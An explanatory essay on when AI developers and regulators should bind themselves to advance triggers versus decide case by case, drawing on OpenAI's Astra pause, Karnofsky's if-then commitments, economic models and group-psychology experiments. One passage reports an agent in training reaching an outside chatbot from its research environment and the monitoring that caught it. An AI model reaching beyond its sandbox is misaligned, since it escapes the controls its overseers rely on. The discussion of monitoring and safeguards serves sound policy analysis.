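# Pre-committed triggers and case-by-case judgment in institutions facing AI surprises

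## What triggers and case-by-case judgment are

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI had defined that level in advance. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and continued testing.

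What should OpenAI have settled before that day, and what could it sensibly leave until it had the results? Governments and AI developers all face similar questions, because nobody can fully predict what a new model will be able to do. They can write a rule beforehand or decide once they see the facts.

### The terms

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a stated action if a stated observation occurs, such as a particular test result. Discretion, or case-by-case judgment, means deciding what to do after the event, with no action fixed beforehand. A signpost is an observable development that someone has chosen in advance as a sign that a particular future is arriving. A signpost alone is not a trigger because it doesn't commit anyone to act.

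Most AI triggers depend on a capability threshold, a described level of AI ability at which the trigger should fire. An if-then commitment is a public promise that if an AI system reaches such a threshold, the institution will have named safeguards in place (measures that lower the risk, such as tighter security or restricted access) or stop work. Many of these promises also contain an escape clause, which lets the institution set its own trigger aside under stated conditions.

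An institution dismisses a surprise when it fails to act on a real danger, and overreacts when it makes large sacrifices to counter a danger that is absent or small. Institutions dismiss surprises partly because the warning threatens the work their leaders value most. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how easily a company's leaders come to see model development as vital to the company and safety work as a nice extra. Institutions overreact partly because people under threat tend to take in less information, centralize control and fall back on habit (threat rigidity), and because a cohesive group may agree on drastic action without testing the idea (groupthink). Both tendencies can also lead to dismissal.

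### The six parts of a trigger

A usable trigger needs a signal, a threshold, an action, a person who declares the threshold met, a deadline, and a condition for lifting the action. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the most fully worked example. Karnofsky had a stake in the idea. He helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop it in 2023, and he disclosed that he is married to the president of the AI developer Anthropic. His example concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise and fewer still would want to misuse it, but a model that advised as well as an expert would make it available to any determined user.

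The ideal signal would come from an experiment that nobody can run. Two groups of determined amateurs would get basic equipment and the internet, but only one would get the model. Both would be told to make and release a weapon, and the experimenters would count the successes. Karnofsky listed substitutes, from most to least expensive. Testers can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless organism. They can have a human expert on a chat channel stand in for a future model, to learn where advice helps most. Or they can ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the usual method when he wrote.

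A model that does badly on an easy exam probably can't guide an amateur through the whole job, but a good score shows little. For models that pass the easy tests, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. One example is having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model does well even on these, no practical test remains that could show it lacks the dangerous ability, and Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that it has the ability and act on that assumption. Any of these results can mislead. Developers may dismiss a real danger because testers prompted the model badly or denied it tools and so missed abilities it has, or overreact to a model that looks more able than it is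 because it memorized similar questions during training.

Karnofsky calls the threshold a "tripwire". In this example, the model crosses it when its advice gives a malicious actor a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he defines this as, for example, a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Even with these numbers, it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In a trial with twenty amateurs, two successes would be exactly 10 percent and three would exceed it, so one participant's luck could determine the result. Lowering the threshold to 1 percent would trigger the rule for models that add very little danger, while raising it to 50 percent would fail to trigger it for a model with which four in ten amateurs succeed.

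The action restricts both use and storage. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Storage matters because anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, and Karnofsky noted that this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. A dedicated team tests the protections on use by trying to break them, and the developer accepts them only if the team fails.

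The example barely specifies who declares the threshold met. Karnofsky treated this as a question of enforcement and pointed to company policies that keep the board informed and plan for outside audits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's definition of critical ability, is more explicit. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. But the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The people who decide whether to declare the threshold met would therefore bear the commercial cost of declaring it, which leaves clear room for them to dismiss evidence that it has been met.

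Karnofsky's deadline required safeguards to come before the model. Because tests take time and abilities can grow between them, he recommended a buffer, so that the rule takes effect when results suggest the capability is near. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, which he quoted, the company would test whenever effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for gains in efficiency) had grown fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold buffer so that a model should not reach the real danger level between tests.

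A buffer is one way to handle the grey zone, where evidence shows neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Astra was in this zone in early August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as critical. Another way is to set a short deadline and a default action that applies if the question is still unresolved by then. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure in which monitoring software alerts staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

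The last part, the condition for lifting the action, is easy to forget when writing a rule. In Karnofsky's example, the restriction lasts until the developer can implement the safeguards, however long that takes. OpenAI's rule for critical cyber ability similarly required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security standards adequate to that level. When OpenAI published the rule in April 2025, it had not written those standards. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but a model reached it first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the document eleven days after the August announcement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted a large training run on 28 August, once it had put new safety and security requirements in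 place. OpenAI had therefore set the threshold and the action in advance, but it worked out the terms for resuming while work was already on hold.

### Where a trigger is worth writing

In the second Carnegie paper, Karnofsky reserved triggers for risks that met several conditions. There should be a plausible account of how the harm would happen, and the potential damage should be very high (a real chance of more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion). The ability should be described precisely enough to design limit evals, and it should be one that might arrive fairly soon. He also asked that the safeguards be hard to put in place, which is the condition most relevant to the choice between rules and discretion. If an easy precaution would remove a risk, a developer can take it as soon as the risk looks plausible. A trigger is useful when the safeguard is too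 burdensome to install on suspicion and would take too long to build after the fact.

Six candidates came out of this exercise:

- advising an amateur on a basic chemical or biological weapon
- helping moderately resourced state programs to build advanced ones
- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws
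- making professional persuasion far cheaper for the same effect
- automating AI research itself

He offered the list as a sketch, and he thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the two hacking entries than for some of the others.

Such rules appeal politically because people who disagree about the future can agree to the same one. Someone who expects dangerous abilities soon can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks those abilities will never arrive can expect to do little beyond testing. Painter, METR's policy director, makes the same argument. The argument depends on tests that both sides trust, and Karnofsky conceded that developers will probably never be able to rule out entirely that a model has a dangerous ability. He also wrote that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the danger is huge and close.

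### From automatic action to open discretion

Pure rules and pure discretion are the ends of a scale, and most institutions work somewhere between them. Four designs mark out the range.

When a response is automatic, nobody has to make a decision after the event. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on a safety document that OpenAI published that November, describes one such system, which pages security staff and stops the job if monitoring detects that a model in the research environment has reached the internet. This is faster than waiting for a person to decide. In an incident on 20 September, monitoring detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training was sending questions to an outside chatbot, and a person began checking three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the job. A false alarm interrupts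 a computation, but staff can restart it. Automatic action is much harder to defend where a mistaken stop would be expensive or difficult to undo.

A well-drafted escape clause sits further along the scale, as a default that the institution can override if it publishes its reasons. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released or developed a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. METR's suggested wording, which Karnofsky reproduced, would let a company continue if it has "strong reason to think" that rivals are going ahead with comparably dangerous models and has exhausted other ways to reduce the risk. The company would then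 have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's own short version requires only that a rival outside the commitments be close to building a more capable model. These differences matter because a clause that a company can invoke on a suspicion about its competitors does little to bind the company. Painter acknowledged that the clauses still needed work, including on what would count as asking the state to step in.

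A trigger can also require only a review. When Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models for biological risk, experts told it that strict thresholds were hard to define, so it deliberately set a low one. If a model had exceeded it, Anthropic would have consulted specialists and read the transcripts closely to find out whether the danger was real or the threshold was too cautious. Karnofsky's persuasion threshold works in a similar way, because the right response might be to restrict the ability or to let everyone use it. This kind of rule protects well against overreaction, but its only protection against dismissal is that somebody has to look.

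A rule worded as an automatic trigger can still depend on judgment. OpenAI's framework specifies the action, "halt further development", but deciding whether the threshold for it has been met is discretionary. A high test score leads first to a report, and the Safety Advisory Group then applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" and may ask for more research before it recommends anything. An institution inclined to dismiss a warning can therefore do so without breaking the rule, by not declaring that the threshold has been met.

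Open discretion is at the far end. Google DeepMind's first safety framework came close to it. The company named capability levels that would worry it and listed possible safeguards, but left the choice of safeguards for each level to case-by-case judgment, planning to settle it in a later version. In the terms used here, those levels worked more like signposts than triggers, although the company said it would pause or add protections if a model got ahead of its safeguards. Institutions can also choose discretion deliberately. Karnofsky thought that some risks, particularly those that build up through many small incidents, may be too hard to anticipate, and that institutions may handle them best by noticing trouble and reacting to it.

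## Theory: when a rule fixed in advance beats a later decision

*Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (2026), an economic model of whether foundations should commit to a closing date, gives three conditions under which open discretion always does at least as well as a rule fixed in advance. The same decision-maker must make both the early and the late choices, its goals must match society's, and nobody else may change their behavior because of how they expect it to decide. Under these conditions, an institution that waits can still do whatever the rule would have required, and it will know more by then. Most arguments for triggers start from a situation in which one of the conditions fails.

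### Why a well-meaning decision-maker might tie its own hands

The best-known argument for rules is about other people's expectations. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that discretion can lead to a worse result even when policymakers share society's goals and know exactly what their actions will do.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose society would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. A government that decides case by case will build the levees after the houses go up, because by then that is the best choice. People can predict this, so they build. Society ends up with houses in a dangerous place and a bill for flood defences. If the government could have bound itself never to build the levees, rational people would have stayed away. Economists call this problem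 time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan at the start is one the decision-maker will not want to follow later.

The general argument has two periods. In each, the government sets a policy and people make their own choices. What people choose in the first period depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. When the second period arrives, those early choices are in the past, so a government with discretion takes them as given and picks the best policy from there. But the full effect of the second policy includes a further term:

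(change in early choices due to the expected later policy) × (value to society of that change)

Under discretion, a policymaker ignores how people's expectations of a later decision affect what they do beforehand. Kydland and Prescott showed that discretion therefore gives the best result only if people don't react to what they expect or their reactions don't matter.

Their main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment equals u\* + λ(expected inflation − actual inflation), where u\* is the economy's natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. If people expect no inflation, the government can lower unemployment by creating some. People know that it is tempted to, so they come to expect inflation. Their expectations rise until the government no longer gains by creating more than people expect. At that point, actual and expected inflation are equal, so unemployment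 is back at u\* and the country has inflation with no extra jobs. Kydland and Prescott stressed that this happens even though each policymaker considers the whole future. It happens because nothing makes later policymakers count the effect that their decisions, once people anticipated them, had on earlier choices.

An AI developer can face the same problem over safeguards. Suppose that adequate security takes a year to build, and product teams must decide now whether to start. If they expect the leadership to release the model whatever the tests show, because customers and investors will be waiting, they have little reason to build the security. When the test results arrive, the leadership must choose between releasing the model without adequate security and accepting a long, unplanned delay. Releasing it may then be the better option for the company. A trigger could have prevented this by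 giving the product teams a reason to build the security in time, but only if they believed that the leadership would obey it.

The time-inconsistency argument applies only when people plan around what they think the authorities will do. Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* applies the idea to bank regulation, taxes and inflation, where people do plan this way. If a surprise is so strange that nobody would have prepared for it under any rule, time inconsistency gives no reason to write a rule for it in advance.

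### What it costs to decide early

Part of the case for waiting is that rules take work to write. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared rules, whose content lawmakers set before anyone acts, with standards, whose content a court sets afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unsafe speed is a standard. Triggers correspond to rules. Discretion is close to a standard, although an institution with full discretion may not have announced the aim by which it will judge.

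Kaplow's first point was that rules typically take more work to create, because someone must work out the answers in advance. Standards tend to take more work to use, because people must guess what the standard requires and a court must then decide. The better choice therefore depends on how often the situation comes up. Suppose writing a good rule takes 100 hours of expert work and judging a single case without one takes 20. The rule saves work from the sixth case onwards, but wastes 80 hours if the case arises only once.

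AI developers run similar tests on one model after another, so they would often use a rule for interpreting those tests. A completely new kind of surprise may happen only once. An institution that tried to write a response in advance to every possible surprise of this kind would spend most of its effort on events that never occur.

Kaplow's second point favors rules. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content they will learn only later. An engineer who knows which test result will require which security measure can start building it, while one who knows only that the leadership will "act responsibly" has to guess what will be needed.

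He also distinguished how detailed a law is from when someone decides its content, two questions that people often confuse. A common objection to triggers is that a fixed threshold covers some harmless cases and misses some dangerous ones, but this applies mostly to simple rules. A trigger can combine several tests and list exceptions, while a judge who decides after the event can rely on a crude rule of thumb. A more detailed trigger does take more work to write, so whether it is worthwhile depends again on how often anyone will use it.

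Extra detail can't make up for missing knowledge, however. In the economic model of AI regulation in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026), for example, a regulator promises to keep risk below a ceiling and to let development finish by a deadline, without knowing how productive safety research will be. If the regulator can't rule out very low productivity, no rule can keep both promises in every case the regulator has to allow for. This holds even though the model assumes the AI developer follows the rule perfectly.

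### Rules that can bend

In 1992, the political economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a rule with an escape clause. A policymaker who wants to resist the temptation to inflate appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker responds too little to serious shocks. The policymaker therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would also do the policymaker some harm. After an ordinary shock, that harm outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can keep to a strict policy. After an extreme shock the benefit would be greater, and the banker, knowing this, changes the policy enough to avoid being dismissed.

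The result depends on how large the penalty for overriding the rule is. If there is no penalty, the policymaker will override the rule whenever it is tempted to, which is the same as having discretion. If the penalty is prohibitive, the rule is completely rigid. Suppose an AI developer's leaders would gain 3 units from overriding a trigger for ordinary commercial reasons and 20 units from overriding it when a test is plainly faulty and is holding up a harmless model. Any penalty between 3 and 20 units would stop the first kind of override and allow the second.

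This approach has a weakness in a company. The cost filters overrides by how much the leaders want them, and leaders can strongly want an override for a bad reason. If a rival's launch makes an unsafe release worth 30 units to them, a cost of 10 won't stop them.

Someone also has to impose the penalty for breaking a commitment. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann later proposed an "audience-cost" theory, in which commitments can be both credible and flexible because those watching penalize whoever breaks them. The disclosures that METR's suggested escape clause requires would create such an audience, but the company faces little penalty if nobody who receives them reacts. The clause can also weaken if everyone at the company expects the leaders to invoke it, because nobody then prepares the safeguards, and their absence gives the leaders a stronger reason to invoke it.

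An institution could limit the number of overrides instead of penalizing each one. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models frontline workers who can override an algorithm's recommendation only a limited number of times. The best policy is to override when the gain exceeds a threshold that depends on circumstances, such as how many overrides remain. In the paper's data, caseworkers' overrides peaked on Mondays and were more frequent early in the fiscal year, though this doesn't show that they used them badly. A developer allowed two overrides a year could easily use both before the case that most deserved one.

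A rule can also adapt to evidence without anyone setting it aside. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator controlling how fast a firm irreversibly scales up a technology that may be harmful. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either cares less about the harm or gains more from success. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information, and makes that path a cap, which it revises as it learns more. The firm may always go more slowly. If it does, it has learned something worrying or sees value in waiting for more news, and under the model's assumptions its caution also benefits society.

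Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that no other scheme gives a better worst-case result. They also proved that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, every other scheme with the same guarantee could give the regulator reason to switch to a clearly better one. The regulator therefore doesn't need the power to bind itself to this scheme. The scheme is an alternative to a fixed trigger for a regulator whose goals match society's and who can impose a prohibitive penalty on a firm that exceeds the cap. Company leaders deciding about their own product are in a different position.

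### How likely must a danger be before it is worth acting?

Whether a rule or a person decides, somebody has to choose how much evidence is enough. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Acting against a harmless model costs F (a false alarm), and failing to act against a dangerous one costs M (a miss). M includes only the harm that the action would have prevented. If the institution acts, its expected loss is (1 − p)F. If it doesn't act, its expected loss is pM. Acting is therefore better when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

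p > F/(F + M)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, an institution should act once the probability of danger reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. An institution whose misses are much more harmful than its false alarms should therefore often act against dangers that probably don't exist, and a false alarm doesn't by itself show that it overreacted. A statement like OpenAI's about Astra, that it could not rule out critical ability, can't settle what to do, because it is compatible with a probability of either 2 percent or 40 percent, and only the second is above a 10 percent threshold.

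The following example uses invented numbers to compare triggers with discretion. One model in five is dangerous, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9. The trigger acts on a test result. Under discretion, a judge decides after seeing all the evidence, and may be under pressure to release the model.

| Illustrative example | Dangers caught | False alarms among harmless models | Loss from misses | Loss from false alarms | Expected loss |
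|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test trigger | 80% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Judge without pressure | 90% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Judge under pressure | 50% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

For the trigger, the loss from misses is 0.2 × 0.2 × 9 = 0.36, because a fifth of models are dangerous and the test misses a fifth of those. The loss from false alarms is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16.

A judge who is not under pressure has an expected loss of 0.26, half the trigger's 0.52, but a judge under pressure has an expected loss of 0.94. If the probability of pressure is q, the expected loss from discretion is 0.26 + 0.68q, so the trigger is better when q is above about 0.38. An institution can therefore prefer the trigger even if it thinks its leaders are good judges, as long as it expects them to decide under pressure quite often.

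That result assumes that the test covers every kind of danger. If a quarter of dangers lie outside it, for example because nobody thought to test for them, the trigger catches 80 percent of the remaining three quarters, or 60 percent of all dangers. Its expected loss rises to 0.88, and the break-even probability of pressure rises to about 91 percent.

Even acting against every model, which has a loss of 0.80, would now be better than using the trigger. A model that doesn't set off the trigger has about a 6 percent chance of being dangerous with the complete test, which is below the acting point, but an 11 percent chance with the gap, which is above it. An institution that continued because a model didn't set off the trigger would then be making a mistake, even though it had followed its rule exactly.

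One way to deal with the gap is to require action whenever the trigger fires and let a judge order action when it doesn't. Suppose the judge's errors are independent of the test's. If the judge isn't under pressure, the test and judge together miss only 4 percent of dangers (0.4 × 0.1), but false alarms rise to 28 percent because either can raise one. The expected loss is about 0.30. If the judge is under pressure, the combination misses 20 percent of dangers and the expected loss is about 0.55. This one-way design is slightly worse than relying on an unpressured judge alone, but much better than relying on a pressured one. It is better than relying on the judge alone whenever the probability of pressure is above about 8.5 percent.

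If a judge under pressure notices only the dangers that the test has already caught, the judge adds almost nothing, and the loss goes back to around 0.9. This could easily happen if the judge relies mainly on the test report. The design helps most when the judge looks at evidence independent of the test, such as how users are behaving or what staff have noticed.

The example also assumes that pressure leads judges to dismiss dangers. A frightened judge might instead catch 95 percent of dangers and raise false alarms on 60 percent of harmless models. That judge's loss would be 0.57, only slightly above the complete test's, because each false alarm adds little loss in this example. But the one-way design does not restrain such a judge. An institution mainly worried about overreaction would want the reverse design, in which judgment can cancel an action but not add one.

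The results depend most on a miss being much worse than a false alarm. If both carry a loss of 1, the acting point rises to 50 percent. The complete test then has a loss of 0.20, no better than never acting, and the one-way design has a loss of 0.23. The judge has a loss of 0.14 under pressure and 0.10 without it, so discretion is better than any of the trigger designs even when pressure is certain. With the complete test, the trigger beats a judge under pressure only if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, and with the gap, only if it is more than six times as bad. The designer could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but the trigger would then catch fewer dangers. These numbers fit Karnofsky's decision to reserve triggers for risks with very large potential damage.

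### What happens when people aim at the threshold

The trigger's 80 percent catch rate may not last once developers have a reason to stay below the threshold. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary economics, Keith Hoskin reworded it, and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

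*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, lists four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified. All four apply to a capability threshold:

- **Regressional.** A test score is an imperfect sign of danger. If a developer makes several versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score, that version probably scored low partly by luck.
- **Extremal.** The score may track danger well among today's models and stop doing so among much stronger ones. The paper notes that this is harder to anticipate, because the change can be sudden.
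- **Causal.** A change that lowers the score may leave the danger untouched. Training a model to refuse exam questions about pathogens, for example, doesn't remove what it knows.
- **Adversarial.** Someone who benefits from a low score may manipulate the test, for instance by choosing weak prompts or withholding useful tools.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They proved that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. If a few models have scores that badly understate their danger, a developer searching for low scores will tend to find those models.

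Some targets withstand this pressure better than others. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) studied English health care in the 2000s, when the government combined targets with what they called "an element of terror". They argued that the system assumed that a measured part of the service could stand for the whole, and that problems of measurement and gaming didn't matter. According to a London School of Economics summary of Bevan's research, targets with sanctions can work if they accurately measure something important that is hard to manipulate, such as hospital waiting times, but can backfire if the target is only a proxy, as in policing. Most AI capability tests are also proxies, so they may carry the same risk.

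In the worked example, moderate gaming is enough to make the trigger worse than a judge who is certain to be under pressure. This happens if gaming lowers the complete test's catch rate from 80 percent to below about 57 percent while false alarms stay at 20 percent. Under discretion, developers have no exact number to aim at, but they can still choose what evidence to show the judge.

### When a rival can keep going

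So far, only one institution has been deciding. If two developers compete, a trigger that stops one of them also changes what the other can gain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyzed this as a game between two rival countries, and companies with similar payoffs would face the same problem. His payoffs are illustrative:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 2.5 each | You get 0.6, rival gets 3.2 |
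| **You advance** | You get 3.2, rival gets 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Each side does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses. Advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. An unconditional trigger, which requires a developer to stop whatever its rivals do, can leave it with 0.6, the worst payoff in the table. Anthropic has used a version of this argument against pausing alone.

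A pause by one country alone can still reduce the danger to everyone. In Gan's scenario, a leader with a six-month lead can halt for 12 months before its rival catches up, because the rival has been learning mostly from the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, while a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. These figures depend on assumed inputs and on the assumption that the danger ends once either country completes its program. They do show that a pause can be bad for the country that pauses but good for the world, which is one reason a developer's own interests may lead it to write too weak a trigger.

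A company can sometimes gain by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two profit-seeking firms whose AI models become dangerous when the models get ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is very high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows, because the period of safety is worth more than the lead it gives up. Between these levels, racing and mutual restraint are both stable. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then resumes racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it keeps racing. A profit-seeking firm would therefore refuse to slow down in this case, even though the loss would be small.

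A conditional promise can change the outcome. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes the basic solution, in which one player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. In Gan's table, the other player then chooses between 2.5 from a joint pause and 1.0 from a race, so it pauses. Thomas Schelling discussed such conditional commitments in 1956, according to the history in *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021). Proposals for common limits on model capability depend on the same logic. But each player must be able to see what the other has committed to, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that revealing this may be impractical.

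The players must also be able to check that each side is keeping the promise. Suppose an inspector discovers a secret advance in time with probability d, and the other side responds by restarting. The cheater then gets 1.0 with probability d and 3.2 otherwise. Cheating stops being worthwhile when d reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. The threat to restart is credible because restarting gives the other side 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. Deterrence therefore requires much less than perfect inspection, although at this level of monitoring a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

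Gan's main result is that such an agreement becomes harder to maintain. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, but only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors therefore have less time to find the violation, and each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the joint pause. In his example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A trigger that imposes a joint pause without an end date or a plan for stronger inspections could therefore fail even if both sides were honest when they signed.

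For companies, the main difficulty is that they develop models internally before anyone outside sees them. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, two firms keep to a safe pace because of a "grim trigger", the threat that if either departs from that pace, both will race forever. They found that, over much of the middle range of risk, this restraint lasts only if the delay before a rival sees a firm's new model is short enough. With a longer delay, a firm can build too large a lead before its rival finds out.

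Neither model allows for false accusations. Gan assumes that every report of cheating is true, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms eventually see each other's progress without error. Real inspectors would make mistakes, and under a grim trigger a single mistaken report could start a permanent race. A temporary restart of the race, followed by new inspections, would reduce the harm from such mistakes but also weaken the punishment for cheating.

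## Controlled experiments on group judgment and on plans made in advance

In the worked example with a complete test, a trigger was better than discretion when the chance that leaders would decide under pressure was above about 38 percent. The example assumed that such pressure makes judgment worse. Psychologists have tested versions of that assumption since the 1970s, mostly by giving small groups of students a problem and varying the threat, the leader or the rules of discussion. Other experiments have tested whether people do better if they decide beforehand what to do.

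### Threat and rigid decisions

In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that when the vital interests of a person, group or organization are threatened, people take in less information, because they attend to fewer things and use fewer channels. Fewer people, higher up, also make more of the decisions. They argued that both effects make the most familiar response more likely.

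At an AI developer, for example, the chief executive might consult only two trusted deputies after an alarming test result, and the three of them might treat it as they treated the last one. They would then do what they are used to doing, which could mean dismissing the danger and releasing the model on schedule, or overreacting and locking down their systems.

The thesis predicts that only some threats make a group more rigid. Staw and colleagues expected a group to unite behind its leader and press for agreement if it blamed outsiders for the threat and thought it could win. If it blamed its own failings or expected to lose, they predicted less cohesion, more dissent and weaker leadership. They also thought habit could be the right response to gradual change, because the old response may still work. Reviewing the research, Plotnick and Turoff (2014) similarly wrote in *Mitigating maladaptive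 threat rigidity responses to crisis* that habitual responses can be effective but often fail against a large, new and unforeseen threat. A surprising AI ability may well be a threat of that kind.

Staw and colleagues built their case from earlier studies, and much of their evidence about individuals came from the 1940s and 1950s. Gladstein and Reilly (1985), in *Group Decision Making under Threat*, tested the thesis on 24 groups, totaling 128 people, that played a management game called Tycoon. As the threat grew, the groups restricted their information processing, as the thesis predicted. The thesis also predicted that the groups would concentrate control in fewer hands, but they did not.

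Other experiments suggest that even the first mechanism holds only under some conditions. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, found that leaders and members under stress became more receptive to what others told them. This is at odds with the idea that leaders tighten control under stress, and it may lead the group to use more information.

One possible explanation is that people's reactions depend on whether they think they can cope. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies of groups whose members disagreed about a decision. People in a "threat" state, who felt that the situation demanded more than they could manage, clung more to their first views and processed information with more bias than people in a "challenge" state, who felt equal to it. If this carries over to companies, staff who have rehearsed their response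 to a dangerous test result might judge it better, whether or not a rule binds them.

*Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* also linked threat to worse results, using a simulated dispute over values and scarce resources. Groups that reported large rises in threat became worse at solving problems, whether their cohesion rose or stayed the same. This is weaker evidence that threat causes poor performance, because a group that is failing at its task may feel more threatened as a result.

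More than forty years of research has not settled when threat rigidity appears. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the literature and found that researchers who use the theory often depart from its core arguments. They called for work on which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions. The experiments therefore don't support citing threat rigidity as a general reason to distrust discretion. There is better support for the narrower worry that a threatened group may look at too little of the evidence.

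### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed a different reason to distrust a group deciding in a crisis. He compared American decisions that ended badly, such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, with successes such as the Marshall Plan. In his account, members of a close group can want agreement so much that they stop testing their plan.

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) presents Janis's model of groupthink as a chain that begins with a fairly cohesive group, which Janis thought necessary but not sufficient. Faults in the organization make groupthink more likely: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a solution, it lacks methodical procedures, or its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. A stressful situation adds to the risk, particularly if members see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's, or if recent failures have shaken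 their confidence.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. The group feels invulnerable and morally right, explains away warnings and stereotypes its opponents. Members censor themselves, press dissenters to conform and believe that everyone agrees, and some appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group. The group then considers too few goals and options, searches poorly for information and reads it selectively. It doesn't reconsider the risks of its choice or the merits of the options it rejected, and it makes no contingency plans.

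In one of the first laboratory tests, in 1977, Matie Flowers trained the leaders of four-person student groups either to invite ideas or to press for their own solution. To vary cohesion, she made up some groups of friends and others of strangers. Each group had to advise a school whose problems included a teacher who could no longer keep order. Groups with directive leaders suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Friendship made no difference. Flowers did not measure the quality of the decisions, so her experiment can't show that directive leadership made them worse.

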